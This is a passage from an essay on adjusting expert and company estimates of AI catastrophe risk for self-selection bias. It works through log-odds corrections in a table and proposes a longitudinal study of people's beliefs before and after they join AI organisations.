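The population's log-odds are −2.94 and the field's are −0.66, so the gap is about 2.29. If half of that gap reflects evidence, the corrected figure is −2.94 + 1.14 = −1.80, or about 14%. The table shows the results for other shares. It also includes results for the AI company in the model, whose staff were selected for optimism and averaged 0.5%.

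| Share of the gap due to evidence | Corrected estimate from the safety field | Corrected estimate from the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| A quarter | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Half | 14% | 1.6% |
| Three quarters | 23% | 0.9% |
| All | 34% | 0.5% |

The answer depends heavily on the share, which nobody has measured. For a reader who thinks shares of none, half and all are equally likely, the resulting probabilities for the safety field average about 18%. This is higher than the 14% for a share of one half because the estimate rises faster at higher shares.

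A reader making a practical decision may not need to know precisely what share of the gap reflects evidence. Suppose she would support an expensive safety rule if the chance of catastrophe were at least 10%. The corrected estimate reaches 10% when about a third of the gap reflects evidence, so she only has to decide whether the field's knowledge accounts for more or less than a third.

Setting the share at zero because a field is self-selected gives no weight to anything its members have learned. If the true share is one half, they have seen evidence about three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and a reader who sets it at zero ignores that evidence. Most heart specialists probably chose their subject because they already thought heart disease was important, but a patient would be unwise to ignore their diagnosis for that reason.

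Readers can also over-correct by counting the same bias twice. If a survey has adjusted its results to include people who left the field, that adjustment has already removed some of the selection effect, so a full correction would be too large. Arguments that readers can check for themselves don't need this correction.

Correcting only one side is a more serious danger. Someone who dislikes campaigners can set the campaigners' share at zero and the companies' at one, and will conclude that the risk is tiny. Choosing each group's share before checking which way it leans would help prevent this. The shares can still differ if there is a reason, such as the companies' access to unreleased models.

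### The missing before-and-after study

The best way to estimate how much of the bias comes from selection and how much from motivated reasoning would be to follow the same people over time. A study would ask them how hard they think alignment is before they join an AI company, safety nonprofit or campaign group, at intervals after they join, and again after they leave. Selection would appear as differences in belief before people join, and motivated reasoning as changes afterward.

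| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Already close to future colleagues | Little change | Little change |
| Better evidence inside | Close to other applicants and outsiders | Moves towards colleagues, as do outsiders who see the same evidence | Stays changed |
| Motivated reasoning or social pressure | Close to other applicants and outsiders | Moves towards colleagues, but outsiders who see the same evidence don't | Drifts back, or towards the next employer's view |

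The study should ask about difficulty directly. Participants could divide 100% among Anthropic's three scenarios and say how likely certain test results would be in each. They could also give both estimates Herd recommends, which would show whether a new colleague had influenced only the second.

A comparison group is essential, because AI news changes everyone's beliefs. Suppose people who join a company lower their probability that alignment is out of reach from 20% to 10% in two years, while similar people who don't join lower theirs from 20% to 15%. The joiners' odds fall by a factor of 2.25 and the others' by a factor of about 1.4. Only the remaining factor of about 1.6 could be due to the job, and some of that may still come from better evidence.

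People who decline a job may differ from those who accept it. Fellowships could avoid this problem because they often have more good applicants than places. If organisers drew lots among the applicants they rated equally, the winners and losers would start with the same beliefs on average. Like the debating experiments, this would use random assignment, but with people who actually want to work on alignment. A lottery for a few months' fellowship would still provide little evidence about the effect of ten years at a company.

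The study needn't be very large. If individual changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, about 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the debaters' 7-point gap. For an effect that changed the odds by a factor of 2.7, about 16 people in each group would give the same chance.

Keeping people in the study would be harder than finding them. Those who leave a company on bad terms may stop answering or worry that answering would break an agreement, and those embarrassed by their old views may drop out. The researchers would have to keep individual answers secret from employers and funders. Privacy would also help participants change their minds, since someone who has published an estimate may feel obliged to defend it.

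Carlsmith's essay is a public example of the first step, but it covers only one person. Companies and campaign groups could have an independent university team collect the same information from every new recruit. Each year they wait, more of the people most useful to study will join before this information is collected.
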